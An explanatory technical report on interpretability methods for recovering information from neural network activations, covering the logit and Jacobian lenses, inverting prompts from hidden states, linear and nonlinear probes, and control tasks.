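# Recovering information from neural network activations: direct, trained and symbolic methods

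## What does it mean to recover information from activations?

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output by computing long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. Training adjusts the network's weights until the outputs are good, but nobody chooses what the activations contain, and each step produces hundreds or thousands of unlabelled numbers. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work inside, try to recover from those numbers something a person can name, such as the tense of a verb or the count of objects in an image. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviewed one large family of methods for doing this and traced it to experiments from 2015 that predicted grammatical properties from word vectors.

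Researchers can recover information from activations in three broad ways. They can read the activations with the network's own components, fit a separate decoder to examples, or write down a formula for the encoding and check it.

### One sentence through a language model

Take the sentence "Two cats sleep" and a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. The model cuts the text into tokens, which here are the three words, and looks up a starting vector for each one. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. A layer contains an attention step, which moves information between token positions, and usually a small network called an MLP, which works on each position by itself. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it, both steps read from the vector at a position and add their result back to it. This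 running total is the residual stream. If h(ℓ) is the vector that enters layer ℓ at some position, and Δ(ℓ) is what the layer adds there, then

h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + Δ(ℓ).

After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next.

The number two is present at the first position from the start, because the starting vector there identifies the word "Two". The starting vector for "cats" contains no information about the number, but an attention step can write information from "Two" into the stream at "cats", and the vector there may then encode that there are two cats. A later layer may carry this information on to "sleep". In this kind of model, information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones. A small model with twelve layers and 768 numbers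 per vector would compute 39 residual-stream vectors for these three words, or about 30,000 numbers, and the number of cats could be encoded in one of those vectors or in many.

After choosing a layer and a position, researchers still need to specify where in the activation vector to look. Elhage and colleagues note that the residual stream has no privileged basis, which means that rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, leaves the model's behavior unchanged. There is therefore no reason to expect a single entry, such as the fifth number in the vector, to mean anything alone. Researchers instead look for a direction in the vector space and measure how far an activation extends along it with a dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds up the products.

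The residual stream also carries information that the task does not require. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed three vision-language models pictures of simple objects and asked questions with one-word answers, such as whether there was a blue sphere. From the residual stream, they could recover the sphere's material and size, and the colours of objects the question did not mention, with near-ceiling accuracy. Only the sphere's position on a three-by-three grid was harder to recover.

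### Targets, errors and kinds of method

The target is the information to be recovered, which can be a label, a number, a word or the whole input. The recovery error is the difference between the true target and the decoder's output, measured on examples not used to fit the decoder. If the true count is two cats and the decoder returns 2.3, the error is 0.3.

A direct method does not fit anything to labelled examples. The best known is the logit lens, which passes the vector from a middle layer through the unembedding as though it came from the last layer. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, derive a direction for France from the word itself. They run "France" and other country names through the model, subtract the average of the resulting vectors from each one, and use the differences to classify phrases like "the country of the Eiffel Tower".

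A trained method fits a decoder to examples while the network stays frozen. The decoder is usually a probe, and usually a linear one, which computes w·h + c from the activation h, with the weights w and the constant c chosen to make the error on the training examples small. A symbolic method gives a description of how the network builds the activation that a person can read and test. The description may be an equation or, for example, a tensor product representation, which builds a vector from the parts of a structure and the places they fill.

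Ridge regression and the difference between two class means are borderline cases. Neither needs gradient descent, since ridge regression has a closed-form solution and the difference of means takes one subtraction, but this report counts both as trained because they use labelled examples. Even among such simple methods, the choice matters. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of how models rank conflicting instructions, compared the difference of means, a version of it corrected for the spread of the activations, and logistic regression. All three separated the two classes cleanly, but they found very different directions. The average cosine between the plain and the corrected difference of means was 0.022 (a cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle), and even the closest pair reached only 0.296.

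The tuned lens adds a learned correction to the logit lens at each layer. It is a trained method because the correction has to be fitted, even though the training signal comes from the model's own predictions and not from human labels. The "parameter-less" probes in Belinkov's review are direct methods. One example feeds a model's attention weights into a standard parsing algorithm to get a syntax tree. A formula whose constants come from data is still symbolic, as long as its form is explicit enough to check.

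### How to score a recovery

For labels, the simplest measure is accuracy, the share of correct answers, which is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate guessing would be. When a decoder gives a numerical score for a yes-or-no target, researchers often report the AUC (or AUROC), the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a decoder can reach 1 even if every score is far from the correct value.

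For numbers the usual measure is

R² = 1 − MSE / variance,

where MSE is the average squared recovery error and the variance is the average squared distance of the target from its own mean. A perfect decoder has an R² of 1. One that always answers with the mean has 0, and anything worse than that is negative.

These scores don't compare well across targets. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) decoded the speaker's identity from a speech model with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but this doesn't mean that the speaker shapes the activations more than the speech sound does. They also point out that a probe for grammatical category may instead be detecting which word it is, since many words almost always belong to one category.

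### Present, extractable, used

Papers in this field often report that a network "encodes" a quantity. Belinkov noted that the literature uses words like "readability" and "usability" without defining them precisely, and papers tend to conflate at least three claims: the information is present in the activation, a given decoder can extract it, and the model uses it.

Claude Shannon's information theory gives the standard definition of presence. Write X for the activation and Y for the target. The information that X carries about Y is

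I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the target beforehand and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once an observer with unlimited computing power has seen the activation. Presence in this sense is cheap. A layer that merely copied its input would have as much of it as any layer could, because no computation on the input can add Shannon information about the target.

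Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that takes the decoder into account. Their motivating case is a pile of intercepted, encrypted messages. In Shannon's sense the messages are full of information about the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would break the code, but a reader without the key learns nothing. So they fix a class of permitted decoders, V, and define usable information as

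I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average surprise that any decoder in V can achieve when given X, where surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the decoder assigned to the true answer. H_V(Y) is the same quantity for decoders given no input. If V contains every possible decoder, the formula reduces to Shannon's. If V contains only linear predictors with a fixed Gaussian spread, the formula gives the target's variance times the best R² a linear regression can achieve, so the ordinary R² of a linear probe already measures usable information. Processing can increase usable information. Decrypting a message does this, and a layer of a network can too, which is why a probe may do better on a late layer than on the input.

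How much of the information present in activations can be extracted depends on how it is encoded. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a highly nonlinear encoding can combine high total information with low usable information. For example, Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with a nonlinear output stage in place of the usual linear one. The model reached about 95% accuracy, but in runs where it had not arranged the numbers in a circle, a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. Since the model itself could decode the answer from those activations, the low probe score reflects the limits of linear decoders rather than missing information.

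Methods also differ in how much they recover. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) gave language models questions about made-up worlds where, for example, smoking prevents lung cancer. A trained linear probe recovered the answer that the prompt supported at least 96.9% of the time in every model. The logit lens, applied to intermediate activations, recovered it 50.0 to 58.3% of the time, which is at or slightly above chance. The models' own yes-or-no answers were right 35 to 52.5% of the time. Someone using only the logit lens would have concluded that the activations didn't contain the answer.

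Testing whether a model uses what a probe finds requires an intervention, a change to the activations during a run. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained transformers on an arithmetic task and recovered the intermediate steps of the textbook formula with R² up to 1.00. However, the route they tested did not pass those quantities on to the answer. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied a model that counts objects and found mismatches in both directions between what probes could recover and what affected the count. Some activations changed the count although probes could recover little from them.

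Philosophers disagree about what it takes for an activation to represent a property. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires that the activation carry information about the property, that this information be used, and that the activation can be wrong about the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) traces such criteria to a 2023 proposal by Harding and objects that tying them to a particular task makes the resulting judgments less general. *Use and usability* (2026) adds that a representation can be mistaken only relative to a fixed task or a permitted format, such as linear decoders only. For example, if a brain area responds to both faces and face-like objects, and all that matters is what information is there, then the area represents "face or face-like object" and is never mistaken. Recovery errors are likewise relative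 to a stated target and decoder.

### Two values in one vector

A toy case shows where an error can come from. Suppose a network stores two numbers, a and b, in an activation with two entries:

h = a(1, 0) + b(0.6, 0.8).

Both directions have length 1, and their dot product, or overlap, is 0.6. With a = b = 1 the activation is (1.6, 0.8).

A direct readout of a takes the dot product of h with a's direction, (1, 0). It returns 1.6, an error of 0.6, because the dot product includes all of a plus 0.6 of b. The error is not random. It always equals the overlap times b, so if b were −1, the readout would be 0.4. The activation still contains all the information about a and b.

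A linear probe trained on examples in which a and b vary separately does better. To return a every time, the probe needs weights whose dot product is 1 with (1, 0) and 0 with (0.6, 0.8). Only (1, −0.75) meets both conditions. On the activation above, the probe returns 1.6 − 0.6 = 1, the correct value of a. Someone who already had the formula could work out these weights by hand, without examples.

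Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, treat the general case, in which an activation is a sum of many values, each multiplied by its own representation vector, and each value is read with a separate probe vector. They define interference as the dot product of one value's probe vector with another value's representation vector. Exact recovery requires zero interference, but the representation vectors need not be perpendicular to each other. In extreme constructions, a value's probe vector is almost perpendicular to its own representation vector. A probe direction that reads a value well is therefore weak evidence about the direction in which the network wrote it.

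Their main theorem concerns a layer that must store m features, of which at most k are active at once. If any decoder is allowed, a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k) is enough, but a linear decoder needs a number that grows almost as fast as k².

The probe's success in the toy case depended on its training data. If a always equals b in the training examples, then h is always a(1.6, 0.8), and any weights (w₁, w₂) with 1.6w₁ + 0.8w₂ = 1 fit perfectly. The right weights satisfy this equation, but so do infinitely many others. Gradient descent from zero ends at the shortest solution, (0.5, 0.25), which returns the average of a and b. The weights (0, 1.25) fit just as well but return only b. The table gives the R² of each readout as a measure of a, assuming that a and b have mean zero and equal variance.

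| Weights | Value returned | R² if a always equals b | R² if a and b are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), direct | a + 0.6b | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| (1, −0.75) | a | 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.25) | (a + b)/2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1.25) | b | 1 | −1 |

Held-out examples do not reveal the problem if a also equals b in them. When a and b differ, the probe trained by gradient descent does worse than the untrained dot product it was meant to improve on.

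Trained probes can score well on one property while also responding to another. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) starts with an algebraic example. If a and b can only be 0 or 1, the score a + 0.6b ranks every case of a = 1 above every case of a = 0, so its AUC for a is 1 even though it also depends on b. Klein then trained probes to read a reviewer's opinion of a restaurant's service from the activations of two language models, using reviews in which the opinions of service and food agreed 90% of the time. For Qwen2.5-7B, several probes tied for the best AUC, but when only the food opinion in a review changed, their service scores moved by 54% to 83% of the gap between good-service and bad-service reviews, depending on the probe.

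When the two opinions agreed in only half of the training reviews, the shift among the near-best probes fell to between 2% and 28%. Klein attributes part of the remaining shift to geometry, because the directions for food and service had a cosine of 0.65 to 0.83, slightly more overlap than in the toy case. AUC did not predict which probes had the problem, as its rank correlation with this sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across Klein's settings.

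## What can be read out with no training?

Direct methods use no labelled examples, so they avoid the problem Klein found with correlated training data. They rely on the model itself, and researchers can either translate an activation into the model's output vocabulary or run the model on candidate inputs until one reproduces the activation.

### Reading activations as words

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist published the logit lens in 2020, and *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) gives its formula as

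logit lens(h(ℓ)) = softmax(W_U norm(h(ℓ))).

The norm step rescales the vector as the model does just before its output. Multiplying the rescaled vector by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for each token, gives every token a score, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. For example, applying the lens to the vector at "cats" in "Two cats sleep" at every layer gives one ranked list of tokens per layer.

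The final vector is h(ℓ) plus whatever the later layers add, and the logit lens leaves out those additions. It therefore works only if a concept already lies along the direction it will have at the output. Suppose a vocabulary has two words, "cat" with the row (1, 0) and "dog" with the row (0, 1). If a middle layer stores "cat" along (0, 1) and the later layers rotate the vector to (1, 0), the model outputs "cat", but the logit lens returns "dog" at the middle layer.

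Similar problems occur in real models. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Belrose and colleagues, who developed the tuned lens in 2023, found that logit lens readouts favour some tokens and are unreliable in early layers. The logit lens fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

### The Jacobian lens

In 2026 Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, in a paper from Anthropic called *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a lens that estimates what the later layers do. They take the vector at layer ℓ and position t and calculate how much each entry of a final-layer vector would change if each entry of this one changed slightly. The answers form a square table of derivatives called a Jacobian, which has about 590,000 numbers if the vectors have 768 entries. Because the Jacobian varies with the prompt and the position,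 they average it over many prompts, over starting positions t, and over the positions t′ (the same one or later) where the effect arrives. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, write the method as

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) over prompts and over t′ ≥ t,

Jacobian lens(h(ℓ)) = softmax(W_U norm(J(ℓ) h(ℓ))).

In the two-word example, J(ℓ) is the 90-degree turn that takes (0, 1) to (1, 0), so the lens returns "cat". If J(ℓ) is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

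The later positions are important to the Jacobian lens. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, a public review that Anthropic requested from an outside researcher, explains why with the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". A model retrieves facts about Jordan, including basketball, at the token "Jordan", before the word "sport" appears. At that point, "basketball" is a poor guess for the next token but a good guess for a later one. In the original paper's comparisons, versions of the Jacobian lens restricted to a single position did only slightly better than the logit lens.

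For the same reason, a readout from the Jacobian lens is not the model's next-token prediction. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) treats the readout as a description of what a state is "disposed to verbalize" and says that it is not evidence that the model uses the information.

The strongest results in the original paper concern intermediate steps that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. For example, to complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model plausibly has to work out "France" first. Gurnee and colleagues used the lens's directions to swap such intermediate concepts, and the model's final answers changed. In the middle layers, swapping the intermediate concept worked better than swapping the answer. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that the direction for "France" works only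 because it resembles the one for "Paris". In multi-step arithmetic, the intermediate results appeared in separate bands of layers, in the order of the calculation. Directions found by a different method, taking differences between average activations, worked in the same bands.

The reviewer's team reproduced many of the findings on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B, though on some prompts swapping the intermediate concept and swapping the answer worked about equally well. The lens also takes little compute to produce. The original paper averaged over 1,000 prompts, but 10 did almost as well, and the team used 25.

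### Limits of the Jacobian lens

The lens can only return single tokens. Many models split numbers into digits, so a model could have a direction for twenty-two without having a token for it. Some of Qwen's many Chinese tokens stand for whole phrases, so the lens can return those phrases too. The reviewer's team found that it often returned tokens meaning "what does it mean" on ambiguous lines of verse, crossword clues and wordplay. The reviewer suspects that English-centred models have similar states that the lens misses because no single token expresses them. The lens also works best in a limited range of layers, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes.

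Yan and colleagues offer a mathematical account of why it fails in early layers. They compare the averaged Jacobian with the linear map that someone would get by ordinary least-squares regression from a middle-layer vector h to f(h), the average final-layer vector at the same and later positions. If h has a Gaussian distribution, the two are identical:

average Jacobian of f = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹.

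For non-Gaussian distributions, the average derivative and the regression slope can differ a great deal. For f(h) = h³, where h is a single number, both are 3 if h is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. If h is always −1 or 1, then h³ equals h and the slope is 1, but the derivative at both points is still 3. In Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that this discrepancy was largest in early layers and shrank toward the output, as did the error from approximating the later layers with any linear map.

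The Gaussian result also shows that a lens computed directly, without labels, can coincide with a trained regression. The reviewer, however, considers the Jacobian lens much better than the tuned lens, which is a regression, and argues that the difference between them is useful. A regression from "basketball" to the final layer also captures whatever the model tends to compute from basketball in later layers. The derivative used by the Jacobian lens measures the effect of adding slightly more "basketball" to the vector, a change too small to trigger that later processing.

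Averaging can also make the lens less effective. Yan and colleagues measured how strongly each position affects each later one and found that a small share of pairs accounts for most of the total effect. When they rebuilt the lens from the strongest 20% of pairs, the correct intermediate concept appeared among its top ten tokens at an average of 22.1 combinations of layer and position across six tasks, up from 18.7. With only the strongest 1%, the average fell to 16.5. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes another remedy, which sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters and averages the Jacobian separately in each.

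A concept can rank high in the readout without being one of the activation's main components. Gurnee and colleagues describe many activations as combinations of a few lens directions with nonnegative weights. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) compared a concept's rank in the readout with its weight in such a combination and found a rank correlation of only 0.24. The weight was exactly zero in 90.9% of activations.

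*Model Internals Speak Volumes* (Dimofte, Bau and colleagues, 2026) tested the lens as a classifier. Two language models moved an agent through small mazes, reasoning in text before each move. The researchers interrupted the reasoning at various points, made the model choose a direction, and checked whether the lens had given that direction the highest score of the four. The lens was right 26.6% of the time for GPT-OSS-20B and 33.2% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, compared with 25% for guessing. Linear probes at the same layers reached 80.0% and 50.3%. The lens was still useful for choosing which positions to probe.

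### Recovering the input text

When a lens misses something, the information might be absent from the activation, or present in a form the lens cannot read. In *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, under idealized conditions, no information about the input text is ever absent. With probability one, any two different prompts produce different final-layer vectors at the last token, which means the map from prompts to vectors is injective.

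The theorem covers transformers in which information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. The components must be real-analytic, which is a strong smoothness condition that common activation functions such as GELU satisfy. The initial weights must be drawn from a continuous distribution, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

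The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' vectors as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, so, like a polynomial, it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. A polynomial in one variable that isn't zero everywhere, for example, is zero only at a few isolated points, and a random real number has zero probability of being one of them. Nikolaou and colleagues show that the distance isn't zero for all weights by constructing weights that separate the prompts. If the prompts differ at an early token, for example, one attention head can copy that token's information to the last position. Random initial weights therefore avoid a collision with probability one. Training does not produce collisions either, because a step of gradient descent almost never collapses a region of possible weights with volume into a set without any.

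People can still deliberately build a model with collisions, for instance by giving two tokens the same starting vector. Rounding is a more practical concern, because the theorem assumes exact real numbers. GPT-2 small accepts up to 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, so it takes about 16,000 bits to identify one full-length prompt. Its final vector has 768 entries, which at 16 bits each hold only 12,288 bits. There are therefore more prompts than possible vectors, and some prompts must collide. At 32 bits per entry, there are enough possible vectors for every prompt to have its own.

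Such collisions would be extremely hard to find by sampling, and Nikolaou and colleagues found none. They took the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts from sources such as Wikipedia and computer code, compared all of the roughly 5 billion pairs, and counted a distance below 0.000001 as a collision. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.620 apart in the last. They also took the ten prompts with the most similar vectors, added every possible next token to each, and compared the more than 343 billion resulting pairs per model. They again found no collisions, and rounding the weights of several models to 4 or 8 bits did not cause any.

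### Inverting a model token by token

Nikolaou and colleagues used the theorem to build an algorithm called SIPIT, which requires the model's weights and one layer's activations at every token position. For "Two cats sleep", it would work as follows.

1. The vector at the first position depends only on the first token. SIPIT tries a candidate token, runs the model and compares the resulting vector with the observed one. If they match within a small tolerance, it keeps the token. Otherwise it tries another, until it reaches "Two".
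2. The vector at the second position depends only on the first two tokens. Since SIPIT already has "Two", it tries "Two" followed by different candidates until "cats" matches.
3. It then repeats the search for the third position and finds "sleep".

With GPT-2's vocabulary, SIPIT needs at most 3 × 50,257 checks, or about 150,000, to recover three tokens. Testing every three-token text would take over 100 trillion. SIPIT uses gradients to decide which candidates to try first. It still recovers the right tokens when the activations contain errors, as long as the errors are less than half the distance between the vectors of the two closest candidates.

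On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2 small, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. A tenth of the prompts were random strings of tokens, so SIPIT did not depend on the text making sense. Trying candidates in random order also worked but took 3,890 seconds. On versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to 4 bits, SIPIT again recovered every token and tried less than 0.22% of the vocabulary per token on average.

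The theorem concerns only the last vector, but SIPIT needs the vectors at all positions. Nikolaou and colleagues left open how to recover a prompt efficiently from its last vector.

In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) use gradients to adjust a continuous input vector at each position until the model's last-layer activation matches the observed one. They then find the tokens nearest to that vector, run the model on them in order of distance, and keep the first that reproduces the observed activation. If none does, they keep the nearest token.

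On ten-token prompts from GPT-2 small, this recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly with 1,000 adjustment steps and 2,000 candidate tokens per position. Doubling the steps raised recovery to 84%, and also increasing the candidates to 10,000 raised it to 97.5%. Słowikowski and Majewski credit the larger number of candidates for the improvement, but the extra steps also helped.

Of 542 wrong tokens, 417 began with a space, and the most frequent errors involved common tokens such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. Słowikowski and Majewski attribute this to common words having starting vectors that lie close together, so a slightly misplaced vector ends up nearest to the wrong one. The vectors for names, digits and technical terms are farther apart. This is plausible, but the figures are error counts, and common words would account for many errors even if every token were equally likely to fail.

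SIPIT recovered all of the first 100 prompts in the same test set and took 0.65 seconds per token. The gradient method recovered 73% or 96%, depending on the settings, and took 17.8 or 30.6 seconds. Both methods had the same activations, so the gradient method's errors came from its search, not from missing information. These errors are easy to detect. When Słowikowski and Majewski ran the recovered text through the model again, correct recoveries reproduced the activations almost perfectly. If any token was wrong, the accumulated mismatch by the end of the prompt was about ten orders of magnitude larger. Someone who steals activations could therefore check a recovered text without the original.

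### Why lossless does not mean easy to read

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, it is not because the information is missing. This is correct, apart from rounding, but it applies to every property that follows from the text, including those a model has no reason to compute, such as whether the text has a prime number of letters. The theorem also holds for an untrained network with random weights, so it cannot show what a model has learned or which properties it has made easy to extract.

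SIPIT uses the whole model as its decoder, finding the text whose activations match the given ones without interpreting any direction in them. Someone would still have to read the recovered text to learn how many cats it mentions. The theorem guarantees that the activations hold Shannon information about the input, but it does not show that a linear probe, or the model's next layer, can extract a given property. In Ding and Zhang's experiment, for example, a linear probe could extract an answer that the logit lens missed.

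### Reading one checkpoint with another's output layer

Both lenses depend on the unembedding, which the model has to learn during training like everything else. A readout can therefore fail because the hidden state lacks the information in a suitable form or because the unembedding has not yet learned to express it. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, separated these possibilities using Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published checkpoints, or saved copies, from throughout training. They took the final hidden state h from checkpoint t and multiplied it by the unembedding from another checkpoint s:

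logits(t, s) = h(t) W_U(s)ᵀ.

If a different unembedding is applied to the same hidden state, any change in the logits comes from the unembedding. For example, after 1,000 training steps, Pythia-1B gave "is" a higher logit than "are" as the next word in "The keys to the cabinet". When He and colleagues applied the unembedding from the end of training to the same hidden state, "are" had the higher logit.

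Early unembeddings seem to lag behind the hidden states. When applied to the hidden states of step 256, the unembedding from step 1,000 gave an average next-token loss 1.50 nats lower than that checkpoint's own unembedding did (nats are units of surprise based on natural logarithms). For the hidden states of step 512, the reduction was 0.15 nats. A later unembedding might have an advantage merely because its coordinate system has rotated, so He and colleagues also rotated it to match the earlier one as closely as possible, and the improvement remained.

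The same check changed the result for grammar. On a set of sentences like the one about the keys, the final unembedding raised Pythia-1B's accuracy at step 1,000 from 80.0% to 92.5%, but after the rotation accuracy was 56.6%. A rotation preserves all the angles between the rows for different words, so better-organized relations among the words cannot explain the gain. It depended on how the final unembedding was oriented relative to the hidden states.

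He and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict from the hidden state whether the subject was singular or plural. In the larger Pythia-6.9B, the probe was close to perfect by step 512, when the model's own unembedding and the best unembedding from any other intermediate checkpoint were still at chance. Probes given only the prompt's tokens, or random numbers, stayed near chance. The hidden state therefore separated singular from plural along a direction that none of those unembeddings used to distinguish the two verb forms.

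To test whether this gap depends on how fast the unembedding learns, He and colleagues trained models that differed only in the unembedding's learning rate. At a quarter of the normal rate, the model took until step 2,048 to express what a probe could decode, compared with step 1,024 at the normal rate and at four times that rate. Final losses differed by at most 0.06 nats. The evidence comes from one run per setting with small models (31 million parameters), but it suggests that a logit lens applied to an early checkpoint can miss information already in the hidden state.

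### What survives into the logits

The unembedding can preserve all the information in its input. In GPT-2 small, it turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits. If the matrix has 768 linearly independent columns, anyone with the matrix and all the logits can solve for the original numbers. People lose information when they look only at the few highest-scoring tokens.

Fedzechkina and colleagues measured how much information about a picture remains in a small set of logits when vision-language models answer yes-or-no questions about it. They trained linear probes to predict details of the picture from the hidden states, from the final logits, and from the scores for "yes" and "no" that a tuned lens gives at each layer. The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B. The first two results columns give balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across the possible answers) for the object in the question, and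 the last gives the average error in the predicted number of other objects.

| What the probe receives | Colour | Size | Error in number of other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 0.12 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Final logits for "yes" and "no" | 0.14 | 0.56 | 1.78 |
| Tuned lens scores for "yes" and "no" at every layer | 0.62 | 0.81 | 1.13 |
| As many top final logits as there are tuned lens scores | 0.85 | 0.81 | 1.27 |
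| Hidden state, best layer | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.60 |

The two logits that decide the answer contain almost no information about colour. Given two logits for every layer, the probe predicted colour as well as it did from the hidden state. Questions often mentioned the colour, which probably helped, since Fedzechkina and colleagues found that attributes in the question were easier to recover. But the probes also recovered attributes of the object that the question didn't mention. They recovered the number of other objects less well.

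Some companies let users see the 20 highest logits for each token. When Fedzechkina and colleagues gave the probe for colour only these 20, it still reached 0.48, four times the baseline. In a separate test, 100 queries were enough data for such a probe to beat chance.

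## How much of a trained probe's success comes from the activations?

In the experiments above, linear probes recovered several things that the lenses did not. But a probe with enough weights can learn a task from almost any input that differs between examples, so its score means little until researchers know what the same probe would score without the structure they are looking for.

### Fitting a probe

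For a yes-or-no label, the usual linear probe is logistic regression, which turns the activation h into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + c))).

A score w·h + c of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of 2 gives 0.88. Fitting the probe means choosing w and c to minimize

−Σ log(probability of the correct label) + λ|w|².

The second term is a penalty on large weights, known as regularization. If some direction separates the training examples perfectly, the fit never converges without this penalty, because larger weights along that direction always lower the loss. With more than two labels, the probe computes one score per label and applies softmax.

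For numbers, ridge regression minimizes Σ(y − w·h − c)² + λ|w|². Once the means have been subtracted from the activations and the targets, the solution is

w = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹ Hᵀy,

where H has one row per example, y lists the targets and I is the identity matrix. In the earlier toy network, when a always equals b, every row of H is a multiple of (1.6, 0.8). HᵀH then has no inverse, because infinitely many weights fit equally well. Adding λI gives it one, and as λ shrinks toward zero the solution approaches (0.5, 0.25), the same readout that gradient descent found.

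The penalty makes a probe less accurate for quantities that the activations represent with small values. Suppose one entry of the activation is s times the target, the target has variance 1, and λ divided by the number of examples is 0.01. The probe then returns s²/(s² + 0.01) times the target. If s is 1, the probe returns 99% of the true value and R² is almost 1. If s is 0.1, it returns half the true value and R² is 0.75, even though the activation still determines the target exactly. Researchers can avoid this by rescaling every entry to the same variance, or by choosing λ based on accuracy on held-out data (cross-validation).

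A small nonlinear probe adds a hidden layer:

scores = W₂ relu(W₁h),

where relu replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose an activation stores two values, a and b, each either 1 or −1, and the target is whether they are equal. No weighted sum of a and b separates the equal pairs from the unequal ones. But relu(a + b) + relu(−a − b) is 2 if they are equal and 0 if they are not, so two hidden units are enough.

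A larger probe can also fit chance patterns in the training examples. Researchers test on held-out examples to catch this, but most words in held-out sentences also appear in the training data, so a probe that has memorized each word's usual part of speech will still do well.

### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this kind of memorization. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for the part of speech of each word, using about 40,000 annotated sentences and 45 possible tags. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so "cats" might always be a verb. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe has to memorize them word by word. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random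 tags.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All four probes do about equally well on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorize almost any tag for almost any word. Its extra 0.1 points over the linear probe may come from that ability. Hewitt and Liang therefore recommended selective probes.

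They also found that restricting a probe with smaller hidden layers, stronger penalties on the weights or fewer training sentences could raise selectivity for parts of speech without much loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly sets entries to zero during training and was the most popular method at the time, did not do so reliably. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the most accurate probe was not the most selective. A probe with one hidden layer was right 92.3% of the time, against 89.0% for a simpler one, but it did even better on the control task (93.0%).

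Researchers can design control tasks for other shortcuts. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will work when researchers patch it into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat the shuffled control, so they do more than detect position. Their AUROC was higher by an average of 0.284 in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model.

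### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, whatever its size. They take the purpose of probing to be estimating the Shannon information I(X; Y) between activation and target. If H_q(Y | X) is the average surprise of a probe q at the correct labels, then

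I(X; Y) ≥ H(Y) − H_q(Y | X).

The two sides differ by the average divergence between the probe's probabilities and the true ones. A weak probe therefore underestimates the information, and a better probe comes closer to the true amount without exceeding it, apart from sampling error. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the activations encode the structure or the probe has learned the task, because a probe can only learn the task from information in the activations.

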